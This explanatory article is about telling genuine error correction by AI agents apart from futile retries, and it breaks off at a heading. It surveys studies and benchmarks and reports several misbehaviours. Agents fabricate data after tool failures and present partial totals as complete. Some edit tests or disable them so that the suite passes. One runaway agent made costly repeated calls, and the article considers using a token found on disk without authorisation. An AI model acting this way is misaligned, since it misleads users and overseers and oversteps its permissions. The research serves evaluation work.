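# Telling genuine error correction apart from futile repetition in autonomous agents

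## How agents call tools and how the calls fail

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, running it and reading the result. Most actions are tool calls, which go to a program outside the model, such as a file editor, a search engine or a company's billing database. Tool calls often fail, for reasons ranging from an overloaded server to a misspelled file name. After a failure, the agent can repeat the call, change it, look for another way to reach the goal, or stop and report the failure to the person who set the task.

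Any of those four responses can be right. Genuine correction is a permitted response that depends on what the failure showed and makes a correct result, or at least an honest report, more likely. Futile repetition means further attempts, identical or superficially varied, that neither improve the chance of success nor yield useful information. The two can look much the same in a log. An agent that sends six calls in a minute might be narrowing down a fault or making no progress. Anyone who pays for an agent, supervises it or relies on its reports has to tell them apart, and that takes some knowledge of what happens during a single call.

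### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. It cannot open a file or query a database by itself, so developers wrap it in a second piece of software, the harness, which runs the model's tool calls and decides what text the model sees next. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to raise a timeout in a settings file from 30 seconds to 60. The work then goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with a list of the available tools and the arguments each one takes.
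2. The model writes a tool call, which consists of a tool name and arguments. Here it might pick the editing tool and fill in the file's path, the old text and the new text.
3. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the transcript.
4. The harness sends the whole transcript, now a little longer, back to the model, and the model chooses again. It can make another call or answer the user in words.

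The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool, or when the harness stops it. Harnesses commonly enforce a step budget, which is a maximum number of actions per run, though some limit time, money or the amount of text instead. The full record of a run, including every action and result in order, is called its trajectory.

What happens in step 3 when the tool fails? Nothing special, as Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, point out: the failure reaches the model only as more text in the transcript. This is quite unlike an ordinary computer program, where an error that the programmer did not plan for usually halts everything. An agent's loop carries on by default. The error message sits in the transcript among the user's request, earlier results and perhaps thousands of lines of code, and whatever happens next depends on what the model writes after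 reading all of it. Woo and colleagues call the first request that contains a failed result the "decision step". (Where in the transcript the message appears, and in what form, also affects the choice.)

The trajectory can leave out calls that the harness made and text that the model read. Some harnesses retry calls automatically, and LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, offers a ready-made component for this. If a harness retries three times before it passes the result on, the trajectory may show one call where the service received four. The software that Woo and colleagues built can insert an explanatory note into the text that the model reads at the decision step, but the harness's own copy of the history never contains that note. A reviewer who had only that copy could see the agent change course without knowing why.

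### Four kinds of error and the right response to each

Woo and colleagues sort errors by the action the agent should take next. This is practical because the agent has to choose that action.

| Kind of error | Example | Right next action | Same call again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | HTTP 503, service unavailable | Repeat the call, if repeating is safe | May well succeed |
| Fixable | An edit fails because a required field is empty | Call again with the corrected value | Fails the same way |
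| Unrecoverable by the agent | HTTP 403, permission missing | Stop and tell the user | Fails the same way |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing | Depends on the context | Usually fails the same way |

In HTTP, the protocol programs use to communicate over the web, a server returns code 503 when it temporarily cannot handle requests, typically because of overload or maintenance. The request itself may be valid. The same is true when a connection drops or a request exceeds a rate limit (a cap on how many requests a service accepts in a given period). The natural response to all of these failures is to send the same request again, though how many times is a separate question.

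Woo and colleagues note that a timeout alone does not establish that an operation failed. If an agent orders a $200 payment and gets no reply, the bank may have made the payment and only the confirmation may have been lost. Repeating the call could then pay twice. If a call changes something in the world, it is better to check whether the change has already happened before repeating the call.

The fixable example comes from coding agents, whose editing tool typically takes the text to replace, in a field named `old_string`, and its replacement. When the agent leaves `old_string` blank, the tool rejects the edit with a message such as "old_string must not be empty". Sending the same call again will produce the same message. The agent should instead open the file, copy the exact text and call again. If it fills the field with a guess, it avoids this error but will most likely get another one,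 because the guessed text does not occur in the file.

A 403 error means that the server refuses the request. In the version that Woo and colleagues use, a data service requires a token, a kind of password for programs, which the agent lacks. Repeating the request can't supply the token, so the agent should stop calling and report what happened. The error is "unrecoverable" only for this agent with its current permissions, and an administrator might fix the problem in a minute. The agent might even be able to reach the data with someone else's token that it found on the disk. That would make the error go away, but nobody authorised it, and it does not count as correction in the sense above.

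A missing-file error is harder to interpret, because the same message fits several different situations. The agent may have the path slightly wrong, in which case listing the directory will show the right one. Another program may not have created the file yet. The file may not exist because the user was mistaken, in which case the user needs to be told. Or nothing may have gone wrong, if the agent only wanted to check whether the file was there. Woo and colleagues put non-zero exit codes, which command-line programs use to signal that something was out of the ordinary, in the same class. For instance, the search program grep exits with code 1 when it finds no match, which is often what the agent wanted to know. In most of these cases, a quick call that gathers information, such as listing the directory, seems better than repeating the failed call or giving up.

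Faults of these four kinds can also be divided more simply into transient and persistent. A transient fault may clear by itself, so the same call can succeed later, while a persistent fault will remain however often the agent repeats the call. The empty field and the missing permission are both persistent, though the agent can fix only the first. The missing file could be either, since another program may still be writing it and finish in a few seconds. The time available also matters. If a server will be down for three hours and the agent has ten minutes left, the fault is transient, but the agent would do better to report it than to keep retrying.

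An error that surfaces in a tool call may have started earlier. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies and lists 36 types of exception, meaning anything that disrupts an agent's work, across 12 components of an agent system. Only three of the 36 concern tools themselves: a call that goes wrong, a faulty output and an unavailable tool. Many of the others arise earlier, while the agent is interpreting the task or making a plan, and include ambiguous goals, outdated memory and circular reasoning. *SHIELDA* criticizes existing systems for treating an error where it surfaces without tracing it back to its cause. In the earlier example of the missing file, the agent may have renamed a folder an hour ago and still be relying on the old path. Correcting the path in this one call will then work, but the same mistake will recur at the next call that uses the folder.

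The list shows the variety of causes but gives little indication of how common each one is, because it counts types that appear in the literature, not failures in real runs. The four kinds are more useful for judging an agent's next move, while the longer list helps explain why an error that looked fixed comes back.

### Announced and silent failures

The failures in the examples so far are announced, meaning that the agent receives some sign of trouble. MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools, marks such failures with a field called `isError`, which the harness should pass on to the model. A silent failure is a tool result that is wrong or incomplete but carries no error message. For example, an agent might ask for all of March's invoices, and the tool might return the first 50 of 212 and report success. The agent then adds up the 50 and presents the wrong total, although the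 trajectory contains no error message or retry.

Both silent and announced failures can be transient or persistent. ToolMaze, a benchmark that deliberately breaks tools to see how agents cope, combines these distinctions into four cases. A cached price that is out of date until the next refresh is a silent, transient failure. A column of amounts in euros under the heading "USD" is a silent, persistent one. Requesting it again will return the same wrong figures, which the agent might mistake for confirmation.

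Even when a tool reports a failure, the agent usually has to work out the kind of error from the wording. Woo and colleagues cite an audit of MCP servers in which the designated fields flagged 18 of 21 deliberately caused failures but never gave a cause or a fix. The software in *Same Error, Different Recovery* classifies errors by rule. It looks first for explicit flags, then for patterns known from particular agents, then for standard error phrases. If the kind of error is still uncertain, it leaves the result unchanged and adds no advice. That caution seems right, since an agent told that a missing permission is a temporary failure will retry in vain.

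### Why a count of retries cannot settle the question

When an agent requests a data set, receives an error, and sends exactly the same request again, the retry is right if the error was a 503 (service unavailable) but pointless if it was a 403 (forbidden). A program that counts retries finds one in either case, because the agent's actions are identical and only the error differs.

The result of the second call doesn't help much in judging the retry. Retrying after the 503 would have been sensible even if the server was still down a moment later.

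Whether a changed call is a correction depends on the error, so counting only identical calls and giving credit for changed ones doesn't help either. After the empty `old_string`, the agent needs to change the call. After the 403, an agent that rewords its query or asks for fewer rows is still asking for data it has no permission to read. After the 503, changing the arguments is a small mistake, because the original request may have been correct and the new one may not be.

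A low retry count can also hide a failure. Woo and colleagues tested six openly available models of 7 to 35 billion parameters on transient errors, where repeating the call was the correct action. Five of the six repeated it in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. An overseer who ranked these models by how rarely they retry would have put the worst one first. Models of this size are far weaker than the strongest that agents run on in 2026, so the percentages may not carry over.

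Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, describes a case at the other extreme in *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) brought the case to the trade press in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. According to Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, a global financial-services provider had set an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger, with direct read and write access to internal billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a database's marker for a missing entry), and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent then tried repeatedly to force a correction. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

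That is more than four calls a second, at roughly $3.30 each. The fault seems persistent, since trying to format a damaged record again does not repair it. Setting the record aside and telling someone would have cost almost nothing.

Churchill concludes that the agent needed a hard ceiling to halt it, because a dashboard would only have reported the spending afterwards. A ceiling would surely have limited the damage. At the same average price, a limit of 100 calls would have held the bill to about $330. But that limit would also stop an agent on the 101st useful call of a long reconciliation, and it would still allow 100 useless calls.

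## What makes a correction genuine

A correction is genuine if it depends on the evidence, makes a correct or honest outcome more likely, and respects the task's limits. An overseer needs a standard like this because counting calls is not enough to tell a useful 101st call from 100 useless ones.

This definition combines ideas that researchers mostly study separately. Some measure whether agents react to the content of an error, others measure whether a response raises the chance of success, and others check whether a fix is acceptable. Each condition excludes a case that might otherwise be mistaken for a correction.

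### Three cases that fall short

A coding agent writes a patch that fails a test. Without reading the test's output, it writes another patch, then another, until the seventh one passes. The code is now correct and the agent has broken no rule, but it learned nothing from the six failures and would have written the same patches whatever the test had printed.

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, looked for successes of this sort in 1,136 passing runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that counts an issue as resolved when the agent's patch passes the tests. They classed 10.7% of the runs as "Lucky Passes", with rates from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. The category includes blind retries, but also missing checks and fixes that broke something else along the way. A run counts as a Lucky Pass if it scores low on a scale that largely measures resemblance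 to other passing runs of the same task, so a run that took an unusual but well-reasoned route could count too. Blind retrying alone therefore probably accounts for less than 10.7% of the successes.

Even an agent that reads the failure may owe its success to the extra attempt. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, separated the two effects in three very small code models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters). The study took 290 model-task pairs in which eight attempts had already failed, and gave each pair the same number of new attempts under several conditions. When the models saw their failed program along with facts from the test run, they solved 26 of the 290. With generic bullet points in place of the facts, they solved 15 fewer. But models that started afresh, with neither the failed program nor the facts, also solved 26. The facts only made up for the harm of showing the models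 their own broken code. Much larger models may well make better use of such facts, but it seems right to expect their corrections to beat a fresh attempt too.

In the second case, the agent rewords a failed call. Suppose it searches a document store for "Acme capital expenditure 2024", and the tool returns a message that the store holds nothing on Acme. The agent then searches for "Acme capex FY24". It has reacted to the failure and stayed within its permissions, but the new search has no better chance of succeeding than the first.

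Comparing the text of the two calls won't reliably show this. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) classifies consecutive queries by word overlap, which is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words across both. An overlap of at least 0.85 counts as a repeat, and one below 0.25 as a pivot to a new angle. The two Acme queries share one word out of six, so the second counts as a pivot. If an agent corrects a single word in a 14-word query, the overlap is 13 out of 15, or 0.87, and the new query counts as a repeat even if that word was the only thing wrong. The rule is fine for profiling how agents search, which is how the paper uses it. Loop measures, which look for recurring actions and results, have a similar problem.

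The third case is a fix that disables the test, such as marking a failing test as "skip" so that the test suite passes. *TDFlow* (2025) lists this among several ways to make a test pass without addressing the cause. An agent can also rewrite what the test checks, change the test data so that the failing situation no longer occurs, or copy constants from the tests into the program. All of these changes depend on the failure.

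The second condition rules these out only if someone can tell, independently of the test suite, that the code is still wrong. Where the test suite is the only measure of correctness, an agent that tampers with it has "improved its prospects". Sometimes a test is also out of date, so skipping it leaves correct code, although the user never agreed to lose the test. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), which scores agents on repairing planted defects, counts a run as a repair only if every defect is gone and the files that the original change added still contain code. If the defect is gone because the agent removed the feature, the run goes into a separate category.

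*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found no added skip markers, which disable tests, in 504 coding steps by four agents. The agents edited test files in 445 of those steps because the task asked for new tests, so an edit to a test file is weak evidence of tampering by itself. Agents might add skip markers in a different task, with a test that is hard to pass and strong pressure to finish.

### Changing the error and nothing else

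An evaluator can test whether a response depends on the evidence by running the agent from two copies of the transcript that end at the failed call and differ only in the error, such as a 503 (service unavailable) in the original and a 403 (permission missing) in the altered copy. Most agents choose partly at random, so the evaluator needs to sample the next action several times from each copy. The test compares P(a | h, e) with P(a | h, e′), the probabilities that the agent takes action a given the shared history h and either error e or error e′. If the agent repeats the call as often after the 403 as after the 503, then its retry after the 503 did not depend on which error it received, even if retrying looked sensible.

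The two errors have to call for different responses. An agent that treats a dropped connection and a 503 alike has done nothing wrong.

The first study in *Same Error, Different Recovery* runs this test on a larger scale. Woo and colleagues wrote 60 scenarios, each with a transient, a fixable and an unrecoverable version. Their software always produces the same output for the same input, so chance cannot explain differences between versions. Results from one model show why testing a single kind of error is not enough. When a short note replaced the failed call, Llama-3.1-8B repeated the call after every transient error, which was the correct response, but it also almost never stopped after an unrecoverable one. Adding "Do not call any tool again" to the note made no difference in any of 60 trials. The model's perfect score on transient errors seems to have reflected a tendency to call tools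 more than an understanding of the error.

Other studies have varied the evidence differently. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) swapped the recorded result of a call and measured how the probability of repeating the call changed. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) withheld the record that should have decided whether to act, and found that agents may act anyway. A conflicting claim from the person making the request affected the agents more than the missing record did.

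Depending on the evidence is not enough to make a correction genuine, because the evidence can be wrong. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares agents that receive faithful results with agents that receive misleading ones through the same tool, and identifies the main danger as misleading feedback that keeps steering the agent off course. An agent that follows every such result would pass the test above but still end up wrong.

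That leaves two separate questions about any response to a failure, namely whether the action changed and whether the prospects improved.

| | Prospects improve | Prospects do not improve |
|---|---|---|
| **Action changes** | Copying the exact text from the file into an empty field | Rewording a request that the service refuses for lack of permission |
| **Action stays the same** | Repeating a safe call after a 503 | Repeating a call after a 403 |

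Genuine corrections are in the left-hand column, in either row. Lucky retries and forbidden shortcuts can also improve the prospects, and so fall in that column without being genuine corrections. Some benchmarks measure the rows and columns separately. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, defines "adaptation" as the probability that an agent's next action differs from the one that just failed, and "tuning" as the probability that a changed call to the same tool succeeds. An agent that kept rewording a refused request would score 100% on adaptation and zero on tuning.

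The columns concern a run's chances of success, and its final outcome is a poor measure of those. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) studied agents that operate programs through their graphical screens. Among matched runs in which the agent had strayed from the right path, 26% succeeded if it returned within three decisions and 13% if it did not. Yet of 1,301 runs that returned to the path after every observed deviation, only 408 succeeded. Judging each return by the outcome of its run would therefore class most of them as useless.

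### Measuring prospects by running the agent again

A single run shows what happened after the agent responded, but not what would have happened otherwise. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore continued two copies of a run from the same point, one of which took a recovery step first. They counted a rescue when only the copy with the recovery step succeeded, and a harm when only the other copy did.

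In one experiment, an agent did household tasks in a text-based game, and the harness sometimes showed it an outdated view of the room. The recovery step was to look again. In 106 tasks with outdated views, looking again rescued 17 and harmed 10. When the view was already correct, looking again rescued 2 tasks and harmed 6.

In another set of tasks, the researchers had the harness repeat the observation but hide the result from the agent. The full step had rescued ten tasks, and the version without the result rescued eight of the same ten. The agent's prospects therefore improved without any new evidence, which meets the second condition but not the first. The reason is unclear, though an extra turn in the transcript may be enough to move the model off a bad course. Each branch also ran only once, so some of the rescues and harms may reflect how sensitive a run is to small changes in the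 text.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, deal with that problem by running the agent many times from the same point. Suppose an agent has a budget of B steps for a task. After t steps, its history hₜ consists of the task and every action and result so far. The prefix value is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from there:

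V(hₜ) = Pr(success | hₜ, this agent, B − t steps left)

The researchers estimate the agent's chance of success after step t by repeatedly restoring its working environment to its exact state at that point and letting the agent continue from the same transcript. If 12 of 32 continuations succeed, the estimate is 0.375.

The drop at step t is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ), the chance of success that the agent lost at that step. Over a run of n steps, the drops add up like this:

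[V(h₀) − V(h₁)] + [V(h₁) − V(h₂)] + … + [V(hₙ₋₁) − V(hₙ)] = V(h₀) − V(hₙ)

When the drops in V are added up, the intermediate values cancel, leaving V(h₀) − V(hₙ). V(h₀) is the task's ordinary pass rate, and V(hₙ) is zero on a failed run, so the drops on a failed run sum to the ordinary pass rate. Dividing a step's drop by that rate gives the step's share of the loss.

A negative drop means that the value rose, and Shen and colleagues treat it as a partial recovery. But V(hₜ₋₁) already averages over everything the agent might do next, including its usual corrections, so a negative drop marks a step that went better than this agent's steps usually do from that point. If an agent fixes an empty field 99 times out of 100, the value hardly falls when the error appears and hardly rises when the agent fixes it. To credit such routine corrections, one has to compare them with a specific alternative,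 as Xiao and colleagues do.

Two further quantities help decide when to give up on a run. The point of no return is the first step from which the value stays negligible until the end. Shen and colleagues count a value as negligible when the upper end of its 95% confidence bound is below 0.15. A step with 24 continuations meets this standard only if none of them succeeds. The sufficient-evidence point is the step at which the agent's own observations have established what kind of fault it faces. The two points can differ because the point of no return depends on the agent's chances of success, not its knowledge.

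The restart rule compares continuing with starting over. It restarts the run at the first step where R, the probability that a fresh run succeeds within the remaining steps, exceeds V(hₜ) by some margin. Shen and colleagues use a margin of 0.10.

### A five-step example

Suppose an online shop shows wrong totals for discounted orders, and a coding agent has 12 steps to fix the bug. All values are invented.

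| Step | What the agent does | V(hₜ) | Drop | R (fresh start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Receives the task | 0.60 | | 0.60 |
| 1 | Lists the project's files | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| 2 | Reads the discount code and wrongly blames the rounding | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 3 | Runs a script to confirm this and gets an error that points elsewhere | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Rewrites the rounding function anyway | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
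| 5 | Submits the patch, which fails | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The drops sum to 0.60, the initial pass rate. The largest comes at step 2, where the agent only read a file and formed an idea about it. The first error message appears at step 3, so someone searching the record for the first sign of trouble would pick that step. But it is the only step at which the agent's chances rose, because the error gave the agent a reason to think again.

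At step 2, restarting has a 55% chance of success, compared with 20% for continuing, so the restart rule applies. The point of no return is step 4. Restarting then would still succeed 45% of the time, since eight steps remain, but that is 10 percentage points lower than at step 2.

### Where real runs lost their chances

Shen and colleagues measured such curves for a coding agent running on the open model Qwen3.6-27B with a budget of 100 steps. The agent attempted 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified eight times each and succeeded in 68% of the runs. Most tasks were useless for locating failures because the agent solved 77 of them every time and 28 never. The researchers therefore focused on the 21 tasks it solved two to six times, which gave them 47 failed runs they could replay exactly. They ran eight continuations from each regular checkpoint, then added more around the largest drops. Each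 curve took an average of 331 continuations.

In 17 of the 47 runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the loss in the agent's chance of success. In the other 30, the loss was spread over many steps. The largest drop usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit. In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, 9 of 32 continuations from step 5 succeeded, but none of the 32 from step 6 did. The action at step 6 was a harmless file search, and the drop came from the reasoning behind it, because the agent had just attributed the bug to the wrong part of the code.

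Clear recoveries were rare. Estimates rose by 0.25 or more between neighbouring points on 33 curves, but only two curves had a rise too large to be explained by sampling noise. On one of those two, 2 of 8 continuations succeeded from step 60 and all 8 succeeded from step 70, but the run still failed. This rarity is weak evidence of how often agents recover in general, because the study drew curves only for failed runs, and a run with a good recovery is more likely to succeed and so be excluded.

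A much cheaper way to find where a run went wrong is to have a strong language model read the transcript and name the first mistake. Shen and colleagues asked four models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and OpenAI o3) to do this for the 47 runs. The judges labelled a step 162 times and answered "no mistake" 26 times. Shen and colleagues then measured the chance of success just before and just after each labelled step. At 107 of the 162 labels, about two thirds, it did not drop at all. Only seven labels fell on the largest drop, and 43 came after the point of no return. Both GPT-6 judges also found a "first mistake" in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded.

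Many of the judges' later labels mark the step at which the agent acted on a wrong idea, while many of the early ones mark something that reads like a mistake but did no harm, so the problem is not just that labels come too late. Careful reading by a human did not solve it. A software engineer who labelled 30 of the failed runs flagged only one of the ten successful runs, but the value did not drop at five of the engineer's ten labels that the researchers could check.

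Models can still be useful for repairing runs. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), models chose one step in a failed run and supplied one replacement action, and the original agent then continued the run five times. Each model's score was the resulting success rate minus the rate after a placebo, in which the agent's own original action ran again, so that lucky second tries did not count. On 62 failed runs in a simulated back office, the best of 13 models scored 51.3 points above the placebo. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models, although 30 of its 46 labels in the other study fell on steps where nothing was lost. The two studies differ in their tasks and agents, and also in what the models had to do. A well-chosen action can supply a missing fact at a step where the agent had made no mistake, so a model can repair a run without locating the original loss.

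### What restarting gained

Shen and colleagues estimated what a controller would gain by acting on each signal. Restarting at the measured point raised expected success on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at a judge's label lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the judge.

However, the comparison is biased towards the measured point. The researchers had curves only for failed runs, so they assumed the restart rule would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed. For the judges, they restarted successful runs as often as the judges had flagged them. On failed runs alone, restarting at the points GPT-6.1 Sol labelled gave an expected success of 0.32, slightly better than the 0.29 for the measured point. The judges' overall loss came from false alarms on good runs. A controller using noisy estimates of V would also raise some false alarms, so its real advantage is probably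 smaller than in these figures.

The researchers also carried out real restarts, eight for each of the 30 runs that had a restart point. These succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a predicted 45% and an estimated 26% for continuing. The benefit depended on where the restart point was. In 13 of the runs it was step 0, before the agent had done anything, which can only happen when chance has made the estimate for a fresh start too high or the estimate for continuing too low. In those runs, 27 of 104 restarts succeeded, or 26%, about the same as the 27% for continuing. In the other 17 runs, where the agent had actually gone wrong, 66 of 136 restarts succeeded, or 49%, roughly double the 25% for continuing.

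A second, weaker agent, running on Qwen3.5-9B, solved 34% of its runs. The findings on judges held for this agent too. Across 60 failed runs, the value did not drop at 63% of the labels. Restarting at the measured point gained only 0.05, presumably because a fresh start helps less when the agent usually fails. These curves are also harder to interpret because the agent ran out of steps in 58% of the continuations, so a low value could mean that it had gone wrong or was just slow.

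### Cost, replay and dependence on the agent

Measuring prefix values took 331 continuations per failed run, which is too many to be practical for every run in production. About 55 of those only checked the judges' labels, but the rest are hard to cut. In simulations, the full procedure identified the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time, and a version using about half the compute did so 16% of the time. The point of no return can be identified more reliably, because it requires only that the value is low and stays low.

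The method also needs exact replay. Shen and colleagues re-executed every recorded command, compared the results with the originals, and discarded any run that differed. Of 94 runs, 70 passed, and these ran in isolated containers without network access. Replaying an agent that sends emails, moves money or queries a live database would be much harder and would require a faithful simulation of the outside world.

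The values apply to one agent with one budget. A stronger model might recover easily from a point where this one could not. When the researchers reran ten curves with the full budget of 100 steps at every point, the largest drop stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six of them and moved later in four. The value also reflects facts the agent cannot know, so a low value does not prove that the agent made a bad decision. If a server will stay down for the rest of the run, the value is already low when the first 503 arrives, but a retry is still a reasonable response.

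Finally, V(hₜ) covers only part of the definition, because it counts successes regardless of how the agent achieved them. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) goes somewhat further, running an agent forward from a checkpoint with each available action and recording costs and critical errors as well as success. In a benchmark that counts only completed tasks, an agent that gets a 403 error and reports it to the user scores zero, the same as an agent that invents the missing data. To apply prefix values to such tasks, an evaluator would first have to count the honest report as a success.

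## Failures that arrive without an error message

An agent can't start correcting an error until it notices that something is wrong. If a call returns a 403 error, the agent has to decide how to respond. If the same call returns a wrong number and reports success, nothing in the transcript prompts a decision, and the agent moves on to its next step.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a commercial people-search service. A search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees found 28,417 people when the request gave the range as "51,200", the format the service expects. With the more natural "51-200", it found 160,884, the same number as a search with no size limit. The service had ignored the filter and reported success. Writing "vice_president" instead of "vp" produced zero results, also without an error.

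A careful reader might question the zero, but 160,884 looks like an ordinary answer. Li and colleagues had twelve models use services of this kind and fed the real responses back to them. The agents detected the silent failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% of cases they wrongly told the user that no such records existed.

When a request for data is refused, the agent learns that it lacks the data, and often why, but when it receives a plausible partial result, it can build an answer on it without noticing that anything is missing. The evidence of the gap is usually outside the result, for instance in the full table's row count, so the agent has to think to look there.

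### How often agents notice

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, with one fault planted per run. A separate model read what the agent wrote after the affected call and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but in 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that happened to coincide with a fault.

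The three explicit errors were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed argument. They call for different responses, yet agents noticed them at rates within a percentage point of each other. This suggests the agents reacted to the error message more than they checked what the tool returned.

How complete a bad result looks also matters. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool results that never contained a usable value. They counted an answer as dishonest if it presented a value anyway, even a repeated placeholder, or gave a false reason for withholding one. No answer was dishonest when the tool's status field read "error". When the field read "ok" and the value was a redaction mark, 45.3% of answers were dishonest. But when the result broke off before the value, the rate was only 3.5%, presumably because the gap was plain to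 see, which it is not when a table has lost half its rows.

### RetryRealistic

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) studies what agents do after both kinds of failure. Its testbed, RetryRealistic, gives an agent eight tools that work on real files with real permission locks, SQLite databases, a local web server with fixed responses and a restricted command line. There are 30 tasks, each with a known answer, and the minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven depending on the task. Each task also has a second route to the answer, so a fault does not necessarily prevent the agent from reaching it.

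The testbed breaks the first call that matches a chosen tool and argument, so different agents meet the fault at the same point. Three of the nine fault types are transient and clear with a probability of one half on each retry, while the other six never clear. Four agents, each limited to 20 steps, attempted every task three times under every fault that suited the task. That made 2,100 runs with a planned fault, but in 118 of them the agent never made the call that would have triggered it.

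Claude Opus 5.5 graded the final answers against the known ones. "Fabricated" covers any wrong or unsupported value that the agent stated as fact, including a total it correctly added up from incomplete data. "Honest failure" covers reports that the data was unavailable and runs that ended without an answer.

Kaynar and colleagues chose these three outcomes after finding that models could not label behaviour reliably. When two judges sorted 216 runs into categories such as "retry loop" and "goal drift", they agreed on only 67% of them. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.58. On the three outcomes, the same judges agreed on 94% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.91.

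Of the four agents, Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate of correct recovery (18.9%) and DeepSeek-V4 the highest (67.6%). Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 25.9% of its runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 5.5%. But an agent that recovers more often does not always fabricate much less. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered in 62.9% of its runs and Llama-3.1-70B in only 33.0%, yet Haiku fabricated about as often as Llama-3.1-70B, in 19.0% of its runs.

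| Fault | Effect of repeating the call | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Partial again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Fails again | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
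| Login required | Fails again | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Non-zero exit code | Fails again | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | Fails again | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Partial data stands out among these failures. In one run, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported "total revenue across all rows" as $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, the testbed couldn't truncate the output, such as when it was a single row, and left it unchanged.

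Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. In their data, fault type accounts for about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model for about 4%, so the conclusion holds there, but neither factor explains much. The rest presumably comes from the tasks, from interactions between model and fault, and from chance.

### The same fault with three payloads

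The nine faults differ in many ways, including which tools they affect. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they broke the same call in the same way and varied only what it returned. On 27 tasks, the tool returned either a misleading part of the data, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data was unavailable.

| Returned payload | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
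|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

This is much better evidence that the content itself causes fabrication. DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and never after a denial. But the rates for Llama-3.1-8B were much closer, at 37% with partial data and 33% after a denial.

The last column is surprising because the share of honest failures hardly changed here, whereas in the main experiment agents that hit a locked file mostly ended in honest failure. Compared with partial data, a denial lowered fabrication by 19 points and raised correct answers by almost as much. It seems that many agents, once they knew they lacked the data, found it elsewhere instead of giving up.

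### Whether reasoning helps agents notice

When the agents acted without first writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% on partial data. Correct recovery stayed at about 45.5%, so the extra fabrications came from runs that would otherwise have ended in honest failure. Writing out its reasoning apparently gives an agent a chance to note that a result looks incomplete before using it.

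Kraishan's results seem to show the opposite. Reasoning models noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than ordinary models from the same families, although they changed their next action more often. But Kaynar and colleagues removed the reasoning from a given agent, while Kraishan compared pairs of models that also differ in training. Kraishan's measure also counts a fault as unnoticed if the agent said nothing about it, even if the agent spotted it in private reasoning.

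Telling agents to be careful did little in either study. Kraishan added an instruction to check after every call whether the result was as expected, and detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. An instruction never to invent data lowered overall fabrication in RetryRealistic from 17.3% to 13.7%. But on partial data, where an agent can believe it has all the rows and not realize it is inventing anything, fabrication went from 38% to 40%.

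Sethi and colleagues had much more success with a prompt that made the model write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, and dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. But the retrieved results in their tests were visibly unusable, so the model mainly needed an accepted way to report the failure. There is little reason to expect the same effect when the result is a neat table with half its rows missing.

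### Do retries make agents honest?

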